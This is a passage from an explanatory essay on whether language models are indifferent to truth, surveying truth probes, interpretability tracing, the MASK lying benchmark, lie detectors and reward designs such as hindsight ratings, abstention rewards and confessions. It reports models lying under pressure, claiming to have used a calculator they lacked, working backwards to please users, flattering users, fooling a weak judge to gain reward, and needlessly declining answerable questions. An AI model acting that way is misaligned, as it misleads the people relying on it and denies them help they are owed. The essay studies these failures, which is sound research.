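where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two. The first term is small when the probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from answering 50% to everything. Burns and colleagues often got accuracies above 80%, slightly better than the models' own answers, which suggested that the models registered some truths they didn't state. In Levinstein and Herrmann's reconstruction, the probes satisfied the formula almost perfectly but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. At two of the three layers, they had mostly learned to detect the word "not". A probe that answers 100% to every affirmative sentence and 0% to every negated one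 scores a perfect zero on this formula, whatever the facts are.

### What a probe might be reading instead

Better training data can remove some of these failures, but Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a more general objection. People can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and for those statements many other properties coincide with truth. A successful probe might instead be detecting whether a statement is commonly believed, appears in textbooks, or is both true and socially acceptable to assert.

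A network that registered only what people commonly write would appear to register the truth about capital cities, and a probe trained on capitals would then rate as true the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Well-documented myths are useful test cases because they are commonly believed, yet researchers can confidently label them false. They can't settle every such question, since researchers also want to use probes where nobody knows the answer.

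Even a probe that detects truth may not reveal what the network believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. His forecasts are accurate, but they aren't the uncle's opinions, and the uncle goes on buying the wrong shares. Similarly, a probe may accurately classify statements as true or false from activations that the network uses in another way, or not at all.

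This leaves open whether networks can have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann think that tracking the truth could well help a network predict text, and that whether it does is an empirical question. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like. The representation should be accurate where we expect the model to be well informed, coherent across negations and rephrasings, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and most probing research has focused on accuracy.

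### Recent probes

More recent work explains part of the trouble with negation. Poulis and colleagues tested four models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, training a probe at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on simple statements about cities were almost perfect on such statements from the fourth layer, but between the fourth and tenth layers they ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. The problem largely disappeared in the middle layers. The early layers seem to represent whether the parts of a sentence go together before the network has processed "not". Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, though, so a poor choice of layer can't fully explain their results.

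A truth direction can treat statements and their negations consistently without working equally well on every task. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions were reliable mainly when judging a statement required recalling facts. They worked less well when the model had to keep track of intermediate results, as in arithmetic or in counting how many of five cities are in Germany. Telling the model to assess whether a statement was correct also changed the direction and could improve the probe's performance on other factual tasks. A probe may therefore detect a judgement that the model made because of the instruction and might not have made in ordinary conversation.

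*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task transfer poorly to others, and that they transfer better the more similar their directions are. However, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that the direction for affirmative statements and the direction for statements in general become more consistent as models grow more capable, so the poor transfer may partly reflect the limits of less capable models. The evidence supports the claim that networks register whether many simple factual statements are true. It gives much less support to the claim that a network has a single internal marker of truth that it could use or disregard on any subject.

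### Information that doesn't reach the answer

*Inside-Out* (2025) compares what models register with what they express. It pairs correct and incorrect answers to each question and defines knowledge as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. Three open-weight models ranked answers better internally than externally, with an average relative gap of 40%. Sometimes a model internally ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one but didn't produce it once in 1,000 attempts.

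Ranking an answer is easier than producing one, so this apparently unused information may not show indifference. A woman who can't recall a colleague's name may guess wrongly and still recognise the right name when someone suggests it, without being indifferent to what he is called. The comparison works less well once the chatbot has written its wrong answer, because that answer is then part of the network's input. If the network registers that the answer is wrong and continues as before, that is much closer to indifference.

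*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes something more like overriding in Minerva-7B, a small language model. Under pressure to state a fact, the model replaced a correct answer that was available internally. When the prompt emphasised risk, it refused to endorse either of two statements that it distinguished internally. In both cases, the framing affected whether the model's output reflected the information it had. But both results come from one model, and each comes from a separate set of prompts.

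To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the network. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true and altered its activations along a truth direction while it answered. If the model's answers get systematically worse, that is evidence that it was using the direction, but only for that task. A network could use a truth direction to answer "true or false?" but not to write a list of references.

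An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) includes a reward-trained model that never answered truthfully in trials with a rival. A probe could read the true answer from the activations perfectly, yet small pushes along the probe's direction left the number of truthful answers at 0 out of 1,000. The model may still have been using the truth. The true answer was a single bit, like "yes" or "no", so unless the model was avoiding the question, it could hardly have given the wrong answer 1,000 times in a row without using the right one somewhere. It may have relied on a representation of the answer that the probe didn't find, or the pushes may have been too small.

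### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to trace how a network computes particular answers. They built an approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, out of 30 million *features*. These are patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or rhyming. They traced which features strengthened or weakened others on a given prompt, then tested the result by altering those features in the original model.

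One test used the name Michael Batkin, a man Haiku had apparently never encountered. As a base model, Haiku continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When asked as an assistant which sport he plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no record of him.

In conversations, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for well-known people and known answers suppress this group, and the model replies "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the "known answer" features for an unfamiliar name, Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features for Jordan, the model sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical".

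The circuit can also fail. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known machine learning researcher, the model named a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. It replied to the same question about Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, that it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known answer" features, which held back the "can't answer" features. Strongly suppressing the "known answer" features made the model decline to answer about Karpathy too.

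The nurse's article might have come about in a similar way. She didn't name an author, but the circuit also seems to respond to familiar topics, and music before surgery is one. If so, the network had a check on its own ignorance, and the check failed because familiarity is an imperfect sign of knowing a particular paper. A driver who runs out of petrol because his gauge reads too high is mistaken about the fuel, not indifferent to it. This counts against the view that the model produces answers with no regard to what it knows. The experiment also doesn't show that the model registered the Karpathy answer as false, since suppressing the features produced a refusal and not a correction.

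Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. They had to alter the features by much more than their normal activity to get interesting effects. Activating the "unknown name" features also didn't make the model refuse the question about Jordan, so there must be more to the mechanism than the circuit they found.

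### A calculation that never happened

The same researchers also asked Haiku for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. The model claimed to have used a calculator, though it didn't have one, and gave a number. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation and called this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, "making up an answer without regard for the truth".

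For comparison, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a problem that required the square root of 0.64. The model did compute the square root of 64, and it still did so when the researchers changed the answer that the user had suggested. In a third version, the user claimed to have worked out the cosine problem by hand and got 4. The model was going to multiply its cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and reported a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new one. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. Changing one thing at a time shows what the model's answer depends on, which a test of indifference needs to establish.

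The label "bullshitting" fits the model's claim to have used a calculator better than it fits the number it gave. The model lacked the information it needed to work out the number, and its guess may not even have been random. Cosines are most often close to 1 or −1, and the researchers concede that the model could have used that fact or made other computations that their method missed. The claim about the calculator misrepresents what the model was doing, as Frankfurt requires of a bullshitter. But showing that the network disregarded the truth about the calculator would require finding that it registered that it didn't have one.

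### A direction for making things up

Researchers can also look for a general habit of confabulating, without asking whether a particular statement is true. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, directions in a network's activations that correspond to character traits. To find one, researchers have a model answer questions under instructions that call for the trait and again under instructions that don't, then subtract the average activations in one condition from those in the other. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), the instructions for confabulation begin "You are a Hallucination assistant", and the contrasting ones begin "You are a helpful assistant". A similar pair produces a vector for sycophancy. Researchers can use a vector to monitor a trait, or add a multiple of it to the activations to strengthen or weaken the trait.

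If adding such a vector makes a network invent more articles without changing what it has learned, its tendency to invent is partly separate from its ignorance. That would be a good reason to attribute indifference to the network itself. But a model told to be a "Hallucination assistant" is doing as it was asked, and its activations may differ from those of a model that invents an article for someone who wants a real one. Persona vectors may also affect more than the traits they are named after. According to *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), off-the-shelf persona vectors rival steering designed for sycophancy, so a vector can change a behaviour without isolating its cause.

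### Statements under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) avoids the difficulties of reading activations by comparing a model's answers in different situations. Each of its about 1,500 examples concerns a fact that people can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A *pressure prompt* gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal. The researchers also ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief, and a statement under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief. Evasive answers don't count as lies, and neither do statements made when the model has no consistent belief.

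Among ten leading models of the time, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. None was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Another language model interpreted the answers, and its results matched hand labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150. Developers have since replaced these models, so the rates don't describe current ones. But the method measures accuracy and honesty separately, while tests such as TruthfulQA confuse them. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60).

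MASK provides good evidence of overriding, because models can usually give the correct answer when nobody is pressuring them. It doesn't explain invented references, because it excludes cases where the model has no belief to contradict. It also relies on neutral questions to reveal what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann object that no prompt gets outside the "language game", because a neutral question is one more context for the model to respond to. Ren and colleagues partly answer this by asking several related questions. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, and its replies agreed with the test in 83.6% of the clear cases. However, a model may recognise its statement as false on rereading it without having registered this when writing it.

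The word "lie" also goes beyond what the test measures. Suppose a company tells a chatbot to reassure customers that a heater is safe, and the chatbot does so although it has read that the heater catches fire. If it would give the same reassurance about a safe heater, its statement doesn't depend on the truth, and by Frankfurt's standard it may be closer to bullshit than to a lie. MASK's pressure prompts all push toward falsehoods, so the test can't show whether a model would say the same thing if it were true. Researchers could find out by changing the facts and keeping the pressure the same, as the shop experiment already does. Changing the facts would be easy in one of the six categories listed in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), where the prompt itself privately supplies them.

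Cooney (2026) concludes in *Did you lie?* that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe. He tested four detectors on 31 models that had been prompted to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. He also tested them on 13 models that had learned to lie through training, and whose real beliefs he had verified in their written reasoning. Every detector that used activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models. One that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 82%, partly because the verification favoured models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. The detectors may also be unreliable on the shop assistant, because its false claims came from training too. In addition, these detectors look for statements that the network registers as false, and Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector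 Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead people without making such statements.

### When the network is the bearer

A network is itself indifferent to truth if it has information about whether its statement is true, or about whether it knows, and changing that information makes no difference to the statement. This should hold across many facts and wordings, and also when the convenient statement happens to be true. The network doesn't need an attitude toward truth, just as the stuck thermometer doesn't. Nor does it need a single internal direction that represents truth. It might register truth in different ways for statements about cities and for sums, and disregard it in both. It is a further question whether registering a falsehood amounts to *knowing* that it is false, which a definition of misalignment might require.

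Indifference that appears only under a particular instruction belongs less clearly to the network. In the MASK examples, the same network answers correctly when asked neutrally, so the disregard depends on both the network and the prompt. The case for attributing indifference to the network is stronger when it disregards what it has registered during ordinary conversations, without being pressed to. The shop assistant comes closest, since its training had made false claims habitual, but nobody has traced how it processed the product descriptions internally. For invented references, the best evidence concerns an old model with a faulty check on its own ignorance, which is a different failing from disregarding a truth it had registered.

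Even if researchers traced how a network represents the truth but leaves it unused or overrides it, they would know how the indifference works but not what produced it. The same mechanism could result from training on text in which nobody marked the falsehoods, from rewards for pleasing people, or from tests that reward guessing.

Someone who studies only the finished network can even misidentify the cause of its behavior. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit biases in reward models. One of these was a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Features for the biases were active when the model added such verses, and suppressing them cut the probability of a verse from about 48% to 12%. The model had read about this bias, but its trainers had rewarded it only for satisfying others. Someone who had only the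 finished network might reasonably conclude that they had rewarded these verses too.

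## Does the indifference disappear when the training changes?

It is hard to infer from a finished network how rewards shaped it, so researchers can learn more by training copies of one network with different rewards and comparing the results. If the copies differ greatly in how often they make things up, the network's architecture didn't determine that tendency, because they all have the same architecture. If some of the tendency remains under every reward tried, that part may come from something other than the rewards, such as the text used in pretraining or the facts missing from it.

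If a language model becomes less indifferent to truth after training with a new reward, the old reward didn't necessarily cause the indifference. The model might have learned it from its pretraining text, and the new reward might have suppressed it. Before blaming the old reward, researchers also need to check how the model behaved before training with either reward.

### Feedback after the purchase

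The assistants in the simulated shop came from an experiment of this kind. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained some copies of the Llama models on ratings of immediate satisfaction and others on *hindsight* ratings, given after the outcome. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, who read the assistant's advice and chose a product. In the hindsight version, before rating the assistant, the customer also learned whether the product had the feature.

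An assistant's false claim about a microwave can raise a customer's expectations, but it can't change the microwave. Ratings therefore reward false good news if customers give them immediately, but not if they give them after the purchase. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes of a purchase needn't be accurate, as long as the assistant's words can't influence them.

They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8b on 200 people, half of whom got advice from each version. Participants scored −1 if they bought a product without the feature they needed, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 if they bought a suitable product, depending on its price.

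| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both assistants before they learned the outcome, so the conversations alone gave little reason to prefer the better adviser. The original Llama models made far fewer false claims in the shop than the copies trained on immediate ratings, so the old reward helped cause the problem in this case. The new reward didn't merely compensate for a fault that was there before that training.

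The benefits outside the shop were modest. On a set of tests for made-up answers, where higher scores are better, the original Llama-3-8b scored 0.44, the copy trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43 and the copy trained on hindsight ratings scored 0.50. Hindsight works only if the outcome exposes the falsehood. The nurse would discover that the article was invented when she looked for it, but a man who believes that cracking his knuckles causes arthritis may never learn otherwise. In the study with people, participants who bought nothing got no further information, so that kind of feedback wouldn't reveal when an assistant had wrongly denied that a product had a feature.

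### Two models and two rewards

*TruthRL* compares two rewards for answers to factual questions. The first gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The second, a three-way reward, differs only in giving 0 for "I don't know", so guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the model is more than 50% confident.

The researchers applied both rewards to versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B that had already been trained as assistants. They trained the models on one collection of questions and tested them on that collection and three others. The table shows the average share of questions each model answered wrongly without documents to consult.

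| | Before this training | Right-or-wrong reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.4% | 70.6% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.1% | 63.3% | 20.5% |

The architecture doesn't force these models to answer questions they can't answer. But the right-or-wrong reward added only about 9 or 10 points to the errors, and most of the gap between the two rewards comes from the three-way reward correcting a tendency the models already had. That tendency might come from pretraining, or from the rewards that Meta and Alibaba had used earlier.

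The errors can't be divided into independent shares for the model and the reward, because Llama makes more errors than Qwen under the three-way reward but fewer under the right-or-wrong reward. Llama's error rate under the right-or-wrong reward is 63.3%, and Qwen's under the three-way reward is 12.9%, a gap of 50.4 points. If we change Llama's reward first, errors fall by 42.8 points, and switching to Qwen removes the other 7.6. If we switch models first, errors rise by 7.3 points, and changing the reward then removes 57.7. Averaging the two orders gives the choice of model a share of 0.15 points, although that choice makes a difference of more than 7 points under either reward.

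The shares of an effect assigned to each cause can also add up to more than 100%. If an explosion needs both a gas leak and a spark, preventing either would have prevented all the damage, so each accounts for 100% of it. A claim such as "60% of the indifference comes from the objective and 40% from the network" therefore has no definite meaning when the causes interact. We can still say how much a particular change would reduce a particular model's indifference.

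### What the three-way reward teaches

Under the three-way reward, Qwen declined to answer 68.5% of the questions, and its right answers fell from 28.6% of all questions to 18.6%. Declining at random would have cut them to about 9%, so Qwen had learned to decline mainly where it would have been wrong. Llama declined 48.5% of the questions, and its right answers fell only from 36.7% to 31.0%.

When they did answer, both models were still wrong around 40% of the time. This isn't evidence of a deeper indifference, because the reward favours answering whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated model that did so could get up to half of its answers wrong. To test whether any indifference remains, researchers would need to penalise errors more heavily, and even then some errors might come from false beliefs.

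Developers can move the threshold. If "I don't know" earns a points, a guess with probability c of being right pays only when

c > (1 + a) / 2

With a at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the thresholds are 25%, 50% and 75%. *TruthRL* trained Llama with these three values and gave it documents to consult, and the model answered 26.9%, 19.4% and 15.8% of questions wrongly. Raising a from 0 to 0.5 avoided 3.6 wrong answers per hundred questions but lost 6.1 right ones. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that changing this reward directly controlled the trade-off, and that moderate values could cut errors without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

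The method can fail during training, however. A common algorithm samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt at an answer is wrong, any "I don't know" scores above the average and is reinforced. *KARL* (2026) reports that a model that gets most questions wrong early on can fall into an "abstention trap", where it learns to decline before it has learned to answer. Attempts to refine the reward have had uneven results. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the reward for declining according to how consistent the model's sampled answers were, and this beat the fixed three-way reward on 17 of 31 sets of questions.

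### Rewarding honest confidence

A model doesn't have to choose between a flat assertion and silence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q with each answer, and gave it the reward

R = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with probability c of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals c, and its value is then c². The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its real confidence. If it is 70% sure, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.40.

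Not every penalty for miscalibration works. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the squared one, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score about −0.19 on average, even if the model stated its confidence honestly. An answer that was certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, would score 0, so the model would do better to give a useless answer on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained two copies of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that came with paragraphs of evidence, some of them missing. The first copy was rewarded only for correct answers, and the second got the combined reward. They were almost equally accurate (63.0% and 62.1%), but the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.37 for the first and 0.03 for the second. The improvement carried over to six sets of questions on new subjects, but much of it was lost. The gap there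 was 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 for the first copy and 0.21 for the second.

The researchers also measured how often a right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one. For the copy rewarded only for correctness, the figure was 0.50, which is no better than tossing a coin. Its stated confidence didn't depend at all on whether its answers were right. Yet the probabilities that the same network gave to the tokens of its answers reached 0.72, so it had some information about its own reliability that didn't affect the confidence it stated. The combined reward raised the figure for stated confidence to 0.69. (Nobody had trained the other copy to state its confidence, so its failure may reflect a lack of practice and not a habit that the reward had taught it.)

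### "I don't know" as a habit

A model could also learn to produce "I don't know" without learning when that answer is true. It would then be indifferent to the truth about its own knowledge.

Training a model to say "I don't know" can make it decline questions it could have answered, as seems to have happened with one comparison method in *TruthRL*. The researchers had the original model try each training question 256 times, replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" whenever all 256 attempts failed, and trained a copy to imitate these examples. They then gave the copy school mathematics problems, which were not part of its training. The original model solved 83.0% of them, but the trained copy solved 2.4% and declined 91.3%. A copy trained with the three-way reward solved 84.6% and declined only 2.7%, so learning to decline doesn't always have this effect.

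Results for other models are similarly mixed. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about concepts that don't exist. Models that often decline these questions also tend to decline more questions about real concepts, so part of their caution is a general tendency to decline. The models made something up 33.4% of the time when asked what a non-existent concept meant, compared with 16.2% when asked whether the concept existed. The nurse might get a more honest reply by asking whether an article exists than by asking for its findings.

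*Know2Guess* (2026) shows how much less helpful caution can make a model. Qwen3-8B declined every question that had no answer, but it also needlessly declined 36% of the questions that had one. The newer Qwen3.5-9B declined 92% of the unanswerable questions and needlessly declined fewer than 6% of the others, so better models can avoid much of this loss of helpfulness.

### Rewarding a confession

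Developers can also leave the reward for the answer as it is and separately reward honesty about the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a prompt and then, when instructed, writes a *confession*. In it, the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault never lowers the score for the answer.

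In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a number after each sentence, as if it had counted the words. The opening sentence had 11 words but was labelled "(12)". The model wrote in its confession that this sentence didn't appear to have 12 words and that it had not met the requirement.

In tests that OpenAI designed to provoke violations, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. A model that rarely broke instructions would also do well on this measure, so the figure isn't the share of violations that went unconfessed. Most of the failures to confess came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the model didn't recognise.

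If a model's confession reports that it made up a word count, the model had at least some ability to detect the error. That suggests the indifference comes from how developers reward answers, which combines correctness with style, helpfulness and users' preferences. But the model produces the confession after the answer, and checking a finished sentence is easier than writing it correctly. The nurse could learn from a confession that her article was invented only if the model could recognise the invention on rereading. Confessions also don't prevent the bad answer, as OpenAI acknowledges, though they could warn her before she cites the article.

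### Models from different developers

Comparisons between commercial models aren't controlled experiments, because developers rarely change only one thing. They are most informative when two models know about the same amount. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B each correctly described 38.8% of the people and things in the test. Llama declined to answer far more often, so it made something up for 30.0% of them, compared with 58.7% for Gemma.

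*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, allows the same comparison for leading models. It originally contained 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering, which models answer without searching the web. Its *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures what a model does when it can't give the right answer, so a model that makes few errors overall can still have a high rate.

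The test's net score is effectively the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so we can calculate the percentage of wrong answers from the published figures. The table does this for four models. For the two from spring 2026, it uses Artificial Analysis' March accuracy figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro and its April results for the rest. The figures for the other two come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which Artificial Analysis published in October.

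| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Original | 57% | 37% | about 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | Original | 55% | 22% | about 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | v1.1 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered almost the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5.5 gave about 15 more wrong answers per hundred questions. A lack of knowledge can't explain that gap, so a difference in training or in how the companies set up the models probably does. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gave wrong answers far more often. The two halves of the table can't be compared because the October version dropped questions that had become too easy.

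These rankings change quickly. When *AA-Omniscience* launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates, of which the lowest was Claude 4.5 Haiku's at 28%. A low rate also isn't enough to make a model useful. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the test was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that evidently declined to answer nearly everything it didn't know.

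Web search can reduce hallucination without any retraining. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports results from HalluHard, a February 2026 test that uses longer conversations and checks whether cited sources exist and support the claims. Without search, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% and GPT-5.2 Thinking 53.8%. With search, Claude's rate fell to about 30% and GPT's to 38.2%, reversing their order. On research questions, search cut the share of Claude's references that failed the existence check from 38.6% to 7%. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5%. A company could therefore spare the nurse most invented articles by turning on search, but she would still have to check what the real ones found.

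Developers' own figures deserve caution. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the hallucination rate it gave for its new model GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% within hours after the announcement first appeared online. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the model's performance.

### Truthful only for the reward

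This training may not make a model care about truth, if a model can care about anything. A model trained with the three-way reward produces whatever the marking scheme counts as right, much as the shop assistant produced whatever pleased customers, so both may only be pursuing reward. But a calculator's answers depend on the truth although it cares about nothing. By the same standard, a model that declines to answer mainly where it would have been wrong is less indifferent to truth than one that always guesses.

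The objection has more force where the marking is unreliable. OpenAI's researchers deliberately trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool. Over training, this judge scored the model's answers higher while a stronger evaluator scored them lower, because the answers had come to depend on the weak judge's mistakes. The same weak judge also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every violation. OpenAI's explanation is that admitting a violation was the easiest way to score well.

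So a reward can make a model's statements depend on the truth when telling the truth is the easiest way to earn it. For the nurse's references, the marker has to look up the article.

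## When developers release such a system knowingly, is the indifference theirs?

Developers decide whether to pay markers to look up the articles a model cites, and whether a model that still invents articles is good enough to sell. Bergstrom and Ogbunu blame designers who build a program to impress people without taking care over the truth. But a company may instead release an unreliable chatbot because it doesn't know how often the chatbot makes things up, or because it knows and thinks people are still better off with it.

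### Four attitudes to false answers

A company is *ignorant* of its chatbot's errors if it doesn't know roughly how common or how serious they are. It accepts a *trade-off* if it knows roughly how common and serious they are, has weighed the harm against the benefits, and has good reason to think the benefits are greater. It is *reckless* if it knows that the risk is serious and releases the chatbot anyway without a good reason. It is *indifferent* if its decisions don't depend on whether the chatbot's answers are true.

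Indifference means the same for a developer as for a model, except that it concerns decisions rather than statements. We can detect it by asking what the company would have done if the facts had been different. Suppose a company releases a chatbot that invents 5% of its references. The company was indifferent if it would have released the chatbot at any error rate, even if 5% happens to be acceptable. If it would have held the chatbot back at 20%, its decision depended on accuracy, though 5% may still be far too many for a nurse.

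| Attitude | Does the company know about the errors? | What would it do if they doubled? | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | No | Carry on until it found out | It has no measurements, and complaints surprise it |
| Trade-off | Yes | Repair, restrict or delay the product once the harm outweighed the benefits | It measures errors and sets a limit before it sees the results |
| Recklessness | Yes, and it knows they are serious | Perhaps go ahead anyway | Managers overrule staff warnings without a good reason and ignore cheap remedies |
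| Indifference | Perhaps | Exactly what it did before | No decision changes when the measurements do |

Indifference can overlap with ignorance or recklessness. A company that never measures errors because it doesn't care about them is ignorant as well as indifferent, and one that knows about dangerous errors but gives them no weight is also reckless.

Some companies may care about accuracy only because errors lose customers. Their decisions depend on the truth only where customers are likely to notice a falsehood. Such a company would work hard to stop invented references but might do nothing about the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, because people who believe it don't complain when a chatbot repeats it.

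### What the evidence can show

A company that measures its chatbot's error rate is not ignorant of it. OpenAI, for example, announced a hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra. But a company that measures errors could still have any of the other three attitudes, because it can measure them without basing any decision on the result.

A developer's failure to use an available remedy is better evidence of indifference, provided that the remedy is easy to apply and has few drawbacks, which many don't. In *TruthRL*, giving Llama more credit for "I don't know" removed more right answers than wrong ones, and a company could reasonably decide that its customers need the right answers more. It is harder to excuse a company that knows its chatbot invents references and won't add a line about it to the system prompt. Anthropic added such a line for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

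Money spent on training counts in a company's favour only if it is spent on making the model more accurate. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), written for a libel case, cites an expert who testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce hallucination. His examples were RLHF and training on enormous amounts of data. But RLHF made the shop assistants less truthful, so we can't treat spending on it as evidence of concern for truth without knowing what the raters rewarded.

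The same expert argued that checking each answer before the user sees it would undercut a language model's main benefit, producing new text in seconds. A company that reasons this way is making a trade-off, and whether it is a good one depends on the user. Someone who wants a birthday poem benefits from the speed, while the nurse would happily wait half a minute for a program to look up her article.

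A company's advertising can conflict with what it knows about its product. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, compare companies' descriptions of their chatbots with their disclaimers. Microsoft invited people to use Bing to "get an actual answer", but elsewhere warned them that responses might sound convincing but be incomplete or inaccurate. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Google liable for hallucinations*, objects to companies praising their machines as cleverer than people with PhDs and then blaming users for believing them. But a company that promises reliability it knows its product lacks is lying. Indifference better describes cases where the people who write the advertisements have never asked about the error rate.

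Warnings are the most ambiguous evidence. They show that a company knows its chatbot makes mistakes, but it could issue them because it cares about its users or only because it wants to avoid lawsuits.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of one bad release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it a few days later.

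In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback for answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". According to the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

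Such a change can turn an honest model into a flattering one, even if nobody wants that. Suppose that a flattering answer scores 1 point less than an honest one on the primary signal but 2 points more on users' ratings. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI gave no weights.) If ratings make up a tenth of the total reward, flattery lowers the total by 0.7 points. If they make up four tenths, flattery raises it by 0.2 points, so training favours the flattering answer.

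Before the release, the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged that trial by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much they used the model. A model trained to earn approval should do well on measures of approval whether or not it has become sycophantic, so the trial was a poor check on the new reward.

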